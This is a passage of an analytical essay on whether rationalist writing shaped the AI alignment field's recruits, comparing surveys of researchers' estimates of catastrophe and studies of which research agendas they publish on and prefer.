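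The same appeal quotes a much higher estimate of Yudkowsky's influence, from Wentworth. Based on occasional conversations with newcomers, he would not be surprised if most people who entered alignment between April 2022 and April 2023 did so mainly because of Yudkowsky's post "Death With Dignity", which is extremely pessimistic about humanity's chances. The surveys cover several fields and people who were already known to a funder, so their lower figures don't rule out Wentworth's impression. He recalls newcomers saying things like "man, I did not realize how dire the situation looked", which sounds more like people changing their minds than people who were already convinced.

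### Whether people from LessWrong have different priorities

If the rationalist route selected for worry about AI, people who came from LessWrong should give AI risk a higher priority than other people do. No known survey reports priorities by entry route, but Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* comes close by grouping respondents to the 2020 EA Survey by the link that brought them to the questionnaire. The 90 people who came from LessWrong or the Slate Star Codex subreddit gave longtermist causes an average priority of 2.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 in the whole sample. About 46% of them ranked a longtermist cause highest, compared with 51% overall.

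The gap in ratings is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap of five percentage points could easily be chance in so small a group. Both gaps go against what the selection claim predicts. However, respondents who followed a link from LessWrong may not have entered through it, and they were much less involved in EA than average. The ratings also average five categories, including nuclear war and biosecurity, so a group that cared intensely about AI and little about other risks could have a low score. For example, someone who gave AI the maximum of 5 and each of the others a 2 would average only 2.6.

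When Rethink Priorities looked at AI separately in 2018, LessWrong members were more likely than other respondents to make it their top cause, after adjusting for several other differences between them. The same was true of people who had become involved through personal contacts or 80,000 Hours, and the statistical models explained at most 17% of the variation in priorities. I take this as weak evidence of a difference between the groups. It doesn't show whether LessWrong attracted people already inclined to prioritise AI or led them to do so, and prioritising AI is different from having a high p(doom).

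### People missing from the samples

Open Philanthropy's survey is least informative about the early researchers who matter most to the claim. Open Philanthropy looked for people whose careers had come to seem much more promising since mid-2017. On average, respondents first encountered the ideas in 2015, and Rose thinks most of the influences they reported date from 2015 to 2018. By then MIRI had existed for at least 15 years, so the people who joined it because of Yudkowsky's first essays are largely absent from the survey.

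People who came to the field through machine learning are probably underrepresented too. Open Philanthropy preferred to survey people who knew EA ideas well or had a strong relationship with someone in the community, because a long personal questionnaire would not seem strange to them. A professor who began working on reward hacking after reading a conference paper might meet neither condition. Leaving such people out makes the rationalist share look larger than it was.

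Rose describes the data as mostly success stories. People who read the Sequences, tried alignment for a year and left were unlikely to receive a survey invitation, and nobody surveyed the readers who were never interested. Without these two groups, we can estimate the mix of people who stayed, but not entry rates like those in the numerical model of selection.

The surveys also rely on people's memories of what influenced them. In 50 questionnaires that Rose checked closely, about a fifth of respondents named an EA-related influence among their top factors and then, when shown the list, preferred one they had not named. A long novel is easier to remember than a series of conversations with friends, so the surveys may overstate the influence of books and understate that of friends.

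None of the published figures separates people by research agenda. Suppose the Sequences brought in 80% of the people working on agent foundations and 10% of those working on scalable oversight, and that scalable oversight had nine times as many people. The combined share would be 17%, and rationalist writing would look like a minor influence on agent foundations even though it had brought in most of the people working on it.

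## Surveys of researchers' estimates of catastrophe

No known survey asks alignment researchers for both their p(doom) and their route into the field, so any link between entering through rationalist writing and pessimism has to be inferred from differences between employers or professions. Those differences are large. In 2021, MIRI staff put the probability of a drastically worse future almost three times as high as researchers at other safety organisations did, and safety researchers have generally been more worried than machine-learning researchers. But nobody recorded what these people believed before they joined, so the gaps could come from selection, socialisation or both.

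### MIRI staff and other safety researchers

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risk from AI, and 44 replied. Both questions asked how likely it was that the future would turn out drastically worse than it might have been. One gave the cause as "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and the other as AI systems "not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports mean answers of about 30% for insufficient research and 40% for unintended behaviour, with medians of 20% and 30%.

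Bensinger published the individual answers without names. The table groups them by the employer each person gave, and leaves out one respondent who answered with ranges.

| Employer | People | Insufficient research, mean | Unintended behaviour, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 39% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 16% | 35% |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 10 | 19% | 27% |
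| OpenAI | 6 | 13% | 21% |
| None stated | 16 | 33% | 45% |
| Everyone | 43 | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone except MIRI | 38 | 25% | 35% |

The 43 answers average 40% on unintended behaviour and 30% on insufficient research. Without the five people who named MIRI, the means fall to 35% and 25%. Those five answered 98%, 96%, 70%, 70% and 66% on unintended behaviour. Leaving out MIRI's staff changes the medians less, with the median for insufficient research falling from 20% to 15% and the median for unintended behaviour staying at 30%.

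The gap between MIRI and the other named employers is too consistent to be chance. On unintended behaviour, all five MIRI staff gave estimates of at least 66%, while the highest estimate among the 22 people from other organisations was no more than 63%. If estimates were unrelated to employer, the probability that the MIRI staff would give the five highest would be less than 1 in 80,000. Policy specialists at the other organisations don't explain the gap, because all five MIRI respondents did technical research and the ten technical researchers who named another employer had a mean estimate of only 29%.

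Sixteen respondents named no employer, and five of them gave estimates of 66% or more. Some of those five may have worked at MIRI, since Bensinger wrote to 17 people there. If all five did, the mean for everyone outside MIRI would drop from 35% to 27%. They could also have been people who had recently left OpenAI, whom Bensinger contacted as a separate group.

It is much less clear how far rationalist writing explains the gap. MIRI recruited readers of the Sequences, but it was also an obvious employer for anyone who already shared its view of the problem, and its staff then worked alongside Yudkowsky. Other organisations employed rationalists too. If many of the researchers at OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute had also entered the field through rationalist writing, the table mostly compares very pessimistic rationalists with less pessimistic ones. The difference between researchers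 who entered that way and those who did not could then be much smaller than the difference between employers.

Bensinger had expected more pessimism outside MIRI than he found. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations, including MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind, would assign a probability of more than 10% to a claim close to his survey question about insufficient research. In the survey, 11 of the 19 safety and strategy researchers who named one of these organisations gave an answer above 10%. Excluding MIRI, 6 of 14 did. He thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but he also came to doubt his original prediction.

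### Why a similar survey found less worry

Nine months earlier, in August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had surveyed much the same community for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). They wrote to 135 researchers at safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. Respondents gave a mean probability of 23% to an existential catastrophe due to AI, and the median was 10%. The definition included misuse of AI and wars that AI had made worse, so one would expect higher figures than for Bensinger's question, which was only about unintended behaviour.

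The make-up of the two samples explains part of the difference. Of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey, 5 worked at MIRI, compared with only 1 of 43 in the 2020 survey. Bensinger's 27 had a mean of 37% on unintended behaviour. If only 1 in 43 of them had worked at MIRI, and the means had stayed at 80% for MIRI and 27.8% for everyone else, the overall mean would have been (1 × 80% + 42 × 27.8%) / 43 = 29%. That accounts for a little over half of the gap between 37% and 23%. Clarke and colleagues also left out OpenAI, but this can't explain their lower result, because OpenAI's staff were the least worried group in Bensinger's table.

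Wording and format could account for some of the rest. In 2020, respondents chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers look normal. Bensinger let people enter any number. His phrase about the value of the future could also include a future that is good but could have been far better, as one of his respondents pointed out. Another answered 50% to the question on unintended behaviour, then wrote that the answer might be 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. If one person's answer can change that much with the reading of the question, a ten-point gap between two surveys is weak evidence that their respondents held different beliefs.

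Knowing who ran the survey may also have affected whether and how people answered. Bensinger warned that respondents might have known that he worked at MIRI and that he thought the risk was high. Some might have followed the forum argument that prompted the survey and taken their numbers from it. A respondent might raise an estimate slightly to avoid disappointing a pessimistic colleague, and a sceptic might not reply at all. Nobody has measured these effects. Measuring them would require sending identical questions under two different names to random halves of the same list.

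The 2020 survey is useful for studying selection because it recorded how respondents' views had changed. Its "Superintelligence" scenario was the classic one from Bostrom's book, in which a single hostile system quickly becomes capable of taking over the world. Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their probability for this scenario since their first year in the field. If newcomers had mainly absorbed the scenario from their colleagues, most of them should have raised their probability instead. The answers fit better with researchers taking the scenario seriously before they joined the field and later coming to think it less likely.

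However, these estimates concerned only which scenario would be responsible if AI did cause a catastrophe, so a researcher could lower the figure for "Superintelligence" without becoming more hopeful overall. Clarke and colleagues note that almost all the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years. Many respondents would therefore have had few other scenarios to consider when they joined the field. The result also relies on respondents remembering what they used to think.

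By 2020 the field had no dominant account of how a catastrophe would happen, so recruitment had not produced agreement on this question. The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios, and 20% for anything else. For every scenario, at least one respondent put the probability at 70% or more. Most respondents had little confidence in their own estimates, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

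Respondents to the survey also estimated the chance of catastrophe if people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationality did no further work on AI safety and governance. Their mean estimate rose from 23% to 32%. They evidently thought the community's future work would make a considerable difference, as one would expect of people who had chosen to do it. We can't tell from their answers whether they thought differently recruited people would have done better or worse.

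### Safety researchers, academics and engineers

A later survey by Severin Field, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, allows a direct comparison between safety researchers and other AI specialists. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part. Roughly 9% of respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the mean ratings for five of them.

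| Statement | Safety | Academic | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

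The published percentages for each profession fit a total of 86 people, which would put only eight in the safety group. Probably just seven of them rated the statements, because all nine of the group's mean scores are multiples of one-seventh. Even so, safety researchers and academics differed by 1.7 points on whether risks are overstated. That gap is roughly three and a half times its standard error if answers varied about as much within each group as in the whole sample, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But before they answered, Field's safety researchers had been through a fellowship in AI safety, which attracts applicants who already take the risk seriously and then spends months teaching them about it.

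Safety researchers were more confident than academics or engineers that current machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI, by more than a full point on the scale. This doesn't fit the stereotype. If the field had selected for people who doubt current methods in general, safety researchers should have been the most sceptical group. They may still distrust prosaic alignment, because a person can believe both that ordinary neural networks will reach AGI and that nobody will be able to control them.

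Doubt that current methods are enough to reach AGI is common in the wider profession. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on a Romanian technology site, describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. In it, 52.4% said that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% that current methods were enough and 26.2% that they might be. The poll is small and doesn't separate safety researchers from others, but it suggests that much of the doubt about current methods comes from people who work on them.

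Field also asked respondents how well they knew concepts from AI safety and machine learning. In his results, 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. His abstract, however, gives 21% as the share who had heard of it. Only 8% knew much about coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Safety researchers, for their part, knew less than their colleagues about harder machine-learning topics such as Markov random fields, which represent how variables depend on one another.

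People who knew the safety literature were more worried. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but it may equally be that worried people sought the research out.

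His survey included a small experiment that bears on this. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned passages and then rated the statements again:

- Stuart Russell's summary of the case for worrying about alignment;
- an essay by the technologist Bill Joy about dangerous technologies in general;
- an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a dramatic near future;
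- a Wired article on AI misuse that didn't mention AGI or existential risk, as a baseline.

Concern rose slightly after reading, but the change was not statistically significant and was about the same whichever passage people had read. Only 87 participants got past this stage, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The result doesn't support the idea that a single text converts experts, and it is weak evidence about the Sequences, which readers choose for themselves and work through over weeks or months.

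### Estimates from machine-learning authors

The best evidence on the machine-learning side comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley that has surveyed researchers who publish at leading conferences since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, which 352 of 1,634 researchers answered. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler et al., 2022) reports a related survey from 2019, which contacted some of the same researchers again and added new ones. The median researcher gave a 2% probability that human-level machine intelligence would have an "extremely bad" effect in the long run, such as human extinction.

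In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5% and the mean 16%. AI Impacts asked researchers the same question in December 2024 for the latest edition of the survey, and published the results in September 2026. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and analysed responses from 1,580 people. The median doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

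| Respondents | Asked in | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning authors (Zhang and colleagues) | 2019 | 2% | not given |
| Safety and governance researchers (Clarke and colleagues) | 2020 | 10% | 23% |
| Long-term AI risk researchers (Bensinger, unintended behaviour) | 2021 | 30% | 40% |
| Machine-learning authors (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | 5% | 16% |
| Machine-learning authors (AI Impacts) | 2024 | 10% | 18% |

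The survey questions differ, so small gaps in the table mean little. The closest comparison in time is between machine-learning authors in 2019 and safety researchers in 2020, whose median was five times as high. By the end of 2024, the machine-learning authors' median had reached that 2020 figure. Part of the apparent difference in temperament may therefore have been one of timing, with the alignment field reaching the same level of worry several years before the wider profession.

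Progress in AI is one likely reason for the rise. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, while respondents to the 2024 survey gave the same odds for 2042. Worried researchers may also have become more willing to answer.

Machine-learning authors disagree with one another at least as much as they differ from the safety field. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles of a December 2024 survey, evidently the same one, as 1%, 10% and 25%. According to Portfolio, when AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 26% of 1,489 respondents put the chance at 25% or higher. That is nearly 390 people, almost nine times as many as answered Bensinger's survey, and many of them may never have read the Sequences. An alignment team that hired only from this group would look very pessimistic even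 if it recruited no rationalists.

The latest survey probably misses some of the most relevant people. The researchers who ran it think researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. Those companies employ many of the people who work on prosaic alignment.

### Do the surveys exaggerate concern?

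Some researchers think the AI Impacts figures are too high. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the 2023 questions and refused to take part. He thought many of them reflected an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some questions asked respondents to assume that people will eventually build a machine better than humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders linked to effective altruism.

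Katja Grace, the lead researcher, replied that at least one survey should establish whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. She said she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that beliefs within AI Impacts varied more than people assume. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from October 2025, says that everyone who finished the 2023 survey answered two of four versions of the questions about existential risk. The median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the other.

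This is good evidence against the possibility that one badly worded question produced the result. It doesn't fully answer Dietterich's objection, because all four versions asked about extinction or something like it, and asking for a probability may suggest to respondents that it shouldn't be negligible.

Researchers seem much less concerned about existential risk when asked an open question. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, Portfolio reports. Both findings can be true, because a researcher may put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about disinformation. The open question may be more useful for understanding recruitment, because people are more likely to change careers over a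 danger they think about often than over one they rate at 10% in a survey.

The other difficulty is that the researchers who reply may not be representative. In 2023 about 15% of those invited answered, and one reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened the invitation. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who ignored her invitation, suggested to Scientific American that such surveys instead attract people with little email to answer or a strong wish to be heard, which would favour junior researchers.

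*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI. Before the event began, the organisers asked attendees an adapted version of AI Impacts' question. The mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the figure from machine-learning authors. The organisers think self-selection was probably one of the causes, but they had also added a word to the question and used broad answer bands, and AI had advanced since AI Impacts' survey. Attendees had only come to a talk, which is a far smaller commitment than changing careers.

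Forecasters with no professional stake in AI provide a partial check on researchers' estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. In May and June 2026 it asked both groups how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median estimate of 62% among the experts and 70% among the superforecasters, so the superforecasters did not think such an event was less likely than the experts did. However, 50 deaths is far short of extinction, and a forecaster could answer 70% here while putting p(doom) below 1%.

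If the AI Impacts figures are too high, the gap between the machine-learning profession and the alignment field is wider than published. Surveys of safety researchers could be inflated for the same reasons, but probably by less, because their response rates were higher: 38% for Bensinger and 56% for Clarke and colleagues. About 90% of the authors invited to the December 2024 survey didn't answer. If, hypothetically, the nonrespondents' mean estimate was 8%, the mean for everyone invited would be 9%, half the published mean. The gap between machine-learning authors and Bensinger's respondents would then be 31 percentage points instead of 22.

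## Which agendas researchers publish on and prefer

If the rationalist route selected people who preferred theory, theory-first work should be most common where those people gathered. This was true in early 2022, when most writing on the foundations of alignment appeared on the Alignment Forum, while applied work more often appeared in machine-learning papers. However, a few prolific authors wrote much of the theory. Two years later, alignment researchers surveyed through LessWrong and the EA Forum, effective altruism's equivalent, rated theory among the least promising kinds of work.

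### A map of the literature in 2022

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, looked for natural groupings in the field's writing. They analysed 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv, a public server where researchers post papers, often before peer review. They collected the posts in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT, so their results describe an earlier field. They worked in four steps:

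1. They took the title and abstract of each article. Many Forum posts have no abstract, so for posts they used the first two to five paragraphs.
2. They used SPECTER, a language model built for scientific papers, to turn each text into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. Articles about similar things get similar vectors.
3. They compressed the 768 numbers to two with a technique called UMAP, which let them draw every article as a point on a flat map.
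4. They sorted the articles into five clusters with an algorithm called k-means.

K-means starts with k centre points. It assigns each article to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its articles, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The aim is to minimise the total squared distance between articles and their centres, Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − cⱼ‖², where xᵢ is the vector of article i and cⱼ is the centre of cluster j.

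This formula can't determine how many clusters there should be, because more clusters always allow a smaller total, which reaches zero when every article has its own. Kirchner and colleagues plotted the total against the number of clusters and chose five by looking for the bend in the curve, a choice they acknowledge is partly subjective. With four clusters, the theoretical work might have merged with other work, and with six it might have split.

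Kirchner and colleagues named the clusters themselves. For each one, they looked at who had published most, proposed a label, and checked it against the words that recurred in the articles.

| Cluster | Subject | Articles | Two most prolific authors | Top five authors' share, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | AI that acts in an environment | 567 | S. Levine, P. Abbeel | 29% |
| Alignment foundations | Formal and conceptual groundwork | 988 | S. Armstrong, S. Garrabrant | 45% |
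| Tool alignment | AI that turns an input into an output, such as a language model | 593 | J. Steinhardt, D. Hendrycks | 13% |
| AI governance | Politics and economics of advanced AI | 383 | D. Kokotajlo, A. Dafoe | 18% |
| Value alignment | Working out what people want | 670 | S. Armstrong, S. Byrnes | 25% |

The last column adds up the articles by each cluster's five most prolific authors, so it counts an article twice if two of them wrote it together. The cluster sizes are also approximate. They add up to 3,201, which is 356 more than the number of articles analyzed, and Kirchner and colleagues don't explain the difference.

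*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), by other researchers, adopts all five clusters and lists representative work for agent, tool and value alignment. It puts adversarial training (training a system on inputs designed to make it fail) under both agent and tool alignment, so those two clusters overlap.

### Who wrote the theory

Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical work, in which they include foundations, value alignment and governance, tended to appear on the Alignment Forum, and applied work on agents and tools on arXiv. They chart the shares but don't give the numbers.

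Three-quarters of all the articles in the analysis came from the Forum, so it isn't surprising that most foundations work did too. The contrast with the two applied clusters is more informative, but people also discussed plenty of practical work on the Forum. Even if all 707 arXiv papers belonged to the applied clusters, roughly a third of the articles in those clusters would still have come from the Forum.

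Articles were spread less evenly among researchers in the foundations cluster than in any other. Kirchner and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone writes the same number of articles and approaches 1 when one person out of many writes them all. The coefficient is the average difference in output between two researchers, divided by twice the average output. For example, if three people write one article each and a fourth writes nine, it is 0.5.

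Stuart Armstrong wrote 154 of the 988 foundations articles. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, who wrote *Embedded Agency*, contributed 95 and 94. Without each cluster's five most prolific authors, foundations has at least 544 articles left, tool alignment 518 and value alignment 505. The theoretical cluster's large lead therefore came mainly from a few people. This suggests a narrower version of the selection claim, that rationalist writing may have shaped the literature by bringing in a few prolific theorists, even if it didn't fill the field with theorists.

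Kirchner and colleagues did not include authors' names in the text they analysed, yet different people dominated different clusters. Most prolific researchers seem to have kept to one kind of problem. Exceptions included Armstrong, who ranked among the top five in four clusters, and Christiano, who had long been active on LessWrong and ranked among the top five in both value alignment and tool alignment.

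Foundations lay some way from the applied clusters on the map, and the team concluded that it was poorly integrated with applied research. But distance on the map reflects differences in subject and wording, and two researchers can read each other closely while writing about different things. When the team later added more arXiv papers, some fell into the gap between foundations and agent alignment.

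Kirchner and colleagues also found that the field began with foundations research, so anyone who joined early, by any route, joined a mostly theoretical field. Because rationalists were over-represented among early arrivals, their association with theory could partly reflect when they joined.

### Why the Forum is a poor guide to entry route

We can't tell how someone entered the field from where they publish. A machine-learning professor may post on the Forum to get quick comments, and someone who joined because of the Sequences may publish only at conferences. The Forum also accepts less finished work. A researcher can post a partial argument about what it means for an agent to have goals in an afternoon, whereas reviewers at a machine-learning conference would expect a proof or an experiment. Theory would therefore be more common on the Forum than at conferences even if researchers from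 both routes into the field liked it equally.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose rationalists write 70% of Forum posts and 30% of arXiv papers, and that 45% of posts but only 10% of papers are theoretical, regardless of who writes them. With equal numbers of posts and papers, 34.5% of the rationalists' articles would be theoretical, compared with 20.5% of everyone else's. The gap would come entirely from where the two groups published.

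Counting articles also gives more weight to subjects that people can write about quickly. Forum posts usually have one author or a small team, while some arXiv papers have more than 60 authors. A theorist who posts weekly notes can add fifty articles to the count in the year a large team takes to produce one.

Format may also affect the vectors. An abstract summarises a finding, but a blog post may open with a joke or a reply to another post, so SPECTER could place the two apart even if they dealt with the same problem. One could estimate this effect by rewriting a sample of posts as abstracts and checking how far, if at all, their vectors move towards those of the papers.

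Kirchner and colleagues based the cluster labels partly on who wrote the articles. They called one cluster "alignment foundations" after seeing that people known for foundations work dominated it, so using the label as evidence of what those people worked on is partly circular. They also warn that articles in one cluster can use different methods or belong to different agendas. For example, an informal essay about an experiment could be grouped with theoretical work.

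The choice of papers probably matters most. Kirchner and colleagues noticed an implausible fall in alignment papers after 2019 and suspected that their collection had missed recent work. They trained a classifier to distinguish the alignment papers they had from other papers cited in them. Given one of each, it scored the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time. They applied it to the AI section of arXiv and added 4,621 papers that scored above a threshold they chose.

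With those papers included, the Forum's share of the literature falls from 75% to about 29%. Whether the field looks like a community of forum writers or a branch of machine learning therefore depends on which papers are counted. The five clusters still occupied distinct regions of the map, which gives some support to the groupings. The classifier makes errors, so some of the added papers may not be about alignment.

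Researchers disagree about what counts as alignment. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three meanings: that AI reliably does what its users or developers want, that it doesn't worsen social problems, or that it doesn't pursue goals of its own and take over. The term first appeared in research on the third. Training a chatbot to invent fewer facts is alignment in the first sense, but someone worried about takeover may object that it only makes the system more competent. A count of "alignment papers" can therefore include work that many early alignment researchers would have considered irrelevant or even harmful.

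### How insiders group the researchers

Richard Ngo, one of the five most prolific authors in the value-alignment cluster, has sorted researchers by hand into five groups according to what they believe about the risk and how they work. Kirchner and colleagues instead grouped articles by their text.

| Group | Beliefs about the risk | Work | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Very high p(doom) | Very different from mainstream machine learning | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares |
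| Structural risk | Catastrophe more likely than not, through competition and interaction between many systems | Fairly close to machine learning, but unusually speculative | Dan Hendrycks, David Krueger, Andrew Critch |
| Constellation (named after a shared office) | More optimistic than the two groups above; worried about AI seeking power | More conceptual than mainstream machine learning | Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris, Holden Karnofsky |
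| Prosaic | Expect advanced AI soon | Experiments on current systems; sceptical of theoretical arguments | Dario Amodei, Jan Leike, Ilya Sutskever |
| Mainstream | More worried about misuse than misalignment | Closest to ordinary machine learning | Scott Aaronson, David Bau |

At the extremes, Ngo's map matches the stereotype, since the most pessimistic group does the work least like machine learning. But the structural-risk group also thinks catastrophe is more likely than not, and its research is fairly close to the mainstream. If Ngo is right, a high p(doom) doesn't by itself lead people to MIRI's methods. A rationalist background alone doesn't show which group someone belongs to either, since Christiano is a central member of a more optimistic one.

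*A simple alignment typology*, a LessWrong post, also divides views into five groups, from most to least optimistic: sceptics, humanists, empiricists, rationalists and fatalists. Here, too, people who broadly agree about the danger can choose opposite methods. The empiricists and the rationalists both think that alignment is hard and that AGI will arrive soon, but the empiricists want to learn by building, even though this advances AI's capabilities, while the rationalists want to understand as much as possible first.

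These maps are the judgements of two insiders. Ngo cautions that any such division loses a lot of information, and he calls his impression that the groups are about the same size a "gut" feeling. Neither map comes with a rule that others could use to sort researchers and check whether they get the same groups. Both insiders write for the same forum, so the similarity of their maps is weaker evidence than it would be if they had never read each other's work.

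### What alignment researchers preferred in 2024

A survey counts each respondent once, however much they publish, which avoids one of the problems with counting articles. In 2024 AE Studio, a for-profit company that does some alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 members of the EA community. It found virtually all of them by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum, according to its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. It gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent.

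The researchers rated how promising they thought various kinds of work were. In descending order, they favoured:

- evaluations, which test what AI systems can do or tend to do, and interpretability, which studies their inner workings;
- other prosaic approaches, such as removing deceptive behaviour or editing a trained model;
- getting AI systems to solve the alignment problem;
- theory, including provably safe designs and corrigibility, the property of accepting correction from people.

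They also predicted their colleagues' ranking accurately, so the majority view was widely known. A representative of MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring researchers with experienced mentors, replied that its summer 2024 applicants and prospective mentors had similar priorities. Both groups also ranked theory, including agent foundations, last.

This is fairly good evidence against a lasting preference for theory. AE Studio looked for respondents on the forums where such a preference should have been strongest. It also had no obvious reason to want this result, since it favours neglected approaches and expects most of its own to count as theory. The ranking fits Field's finding that safety researchers were more confident than other AI specialists that existing methods could lead to AGI.

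But the survey had no comparison group, so although it can show that theory was not the majority's favourite, it can't show that people from the two routes had the same preferences. Machine-learning researchers who never visit LessWrong might have rated theory even lower. For example, if people from the rationalist route gave theory an average of 0 on a scale from −2 to +2 and others gave it −1, theory could come last in both groups despite a substantial difference between them.

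The survey is also weak evidence about the early field. Most of the researchers were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved for two years or more, so most had joined after Kirchner and colleagues collected their articles. Respondents who named their organisation listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and many others, but none listed MIRI. If MIRI's staff did not take part, the survey missed some of the people most likely to defend theory.

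The need for funding may have excluded other researchers. AE Studio defined eligible researchers as those with current grant funding, and about 80% of the sample had funding of some kind. The MATS representative thought funders seemed to set a high bar for speculative research into new paradigms. Theorists who didn't meet it may have left the field or been ineligible for the survey. If so, the ranking partly reflects what funders support.

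One reader who quit the survey because it was too long suspected that the respondents were mostly junior and less involved. AE Studio replied that about three-quarters had done alignment work for more than a year, and 18% said they led or helped lead an alignment organisation. This addresses the concern that the respondents were outsiders, though a year is a short time to develop research taste.

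The researchers may also have been judging what was practical. A person can love agent foundations and still think that an evaluation is more likely to help within five years. AE Studio suspects they favoured evaluations and interpretability because progress there was quicker, easier to measure and more prestigious. Even so, most doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI.

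AE Studio's statisticians could use respondents' personality scores to predict their views on alignment questions better than chance. The published result on theoretical work is a correlation of 0.19 between supporting it and preferring a smaller sum of money now to a larger one later. That accounts for less than 4% of the variation in support, and with so many possible relationships to test, it could easily be a coincidence. AE Studio suggests that people who discount the future feel less urgency about alignment. That explanation doesn't fit well with the idea that alarm about AI drives people to theory.

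The company has released its anonymised data and a tool for filtering them. The questions it describes cover demographics, personality, role and length of involvement, but not how people entered the field, so the data can't be used to compare routes directly. The closest substitute would be to check whether people with more years in the field rate theory higher. Earlier arrivals were probably more likely to have entered through rationalist writing, so a strong preference for theory among them would support the selection claim. But they could equally prefer theory because alignment was mostly theoretical when they learned it.

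### The spread of agendas by 2025

AE Studio took its categories from *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, a 2023 index of current research. Its compilers call the index subjective and have since produced new editions. *Methodology*, which explains how they made the 2025 edition, describes about 70 agendas in technical work on AGI safety between November 2024 and November 2025.

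Evaluations had become a large enough category to get a top-level section. The compilers also added sections on better training data, giving models a particular character, and written specifications of how models should behave, all of which concern systems that exist now. The main division used to be between controlling AI and understanding it, but is now between "black-box" work, which studies a model from the outside, and "white-box" work, which examines its internals. Both start from a trained model, whereas much of agent foundations concerns agents that nobody has built.

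The compilers say that agendas have become "less charisma-based and more about solution type". If so, a newcomer in 2025 was less likely than one in 2015 to choose a research direction by picking a person to follow. That would weaken any influence the first recruits had on later ones.

The 2025 edition contains about 800 links, compared with about 300 in 2024. Most of that increase probably came from a more thorough search, because the compilers estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year, which would have brought the total to only about 360. They don't publish counts by agenda, so we can't calculate theory's share. They also say they mostly capture work that is easy to recognise as research, which probably leaves out some early-stage theory.

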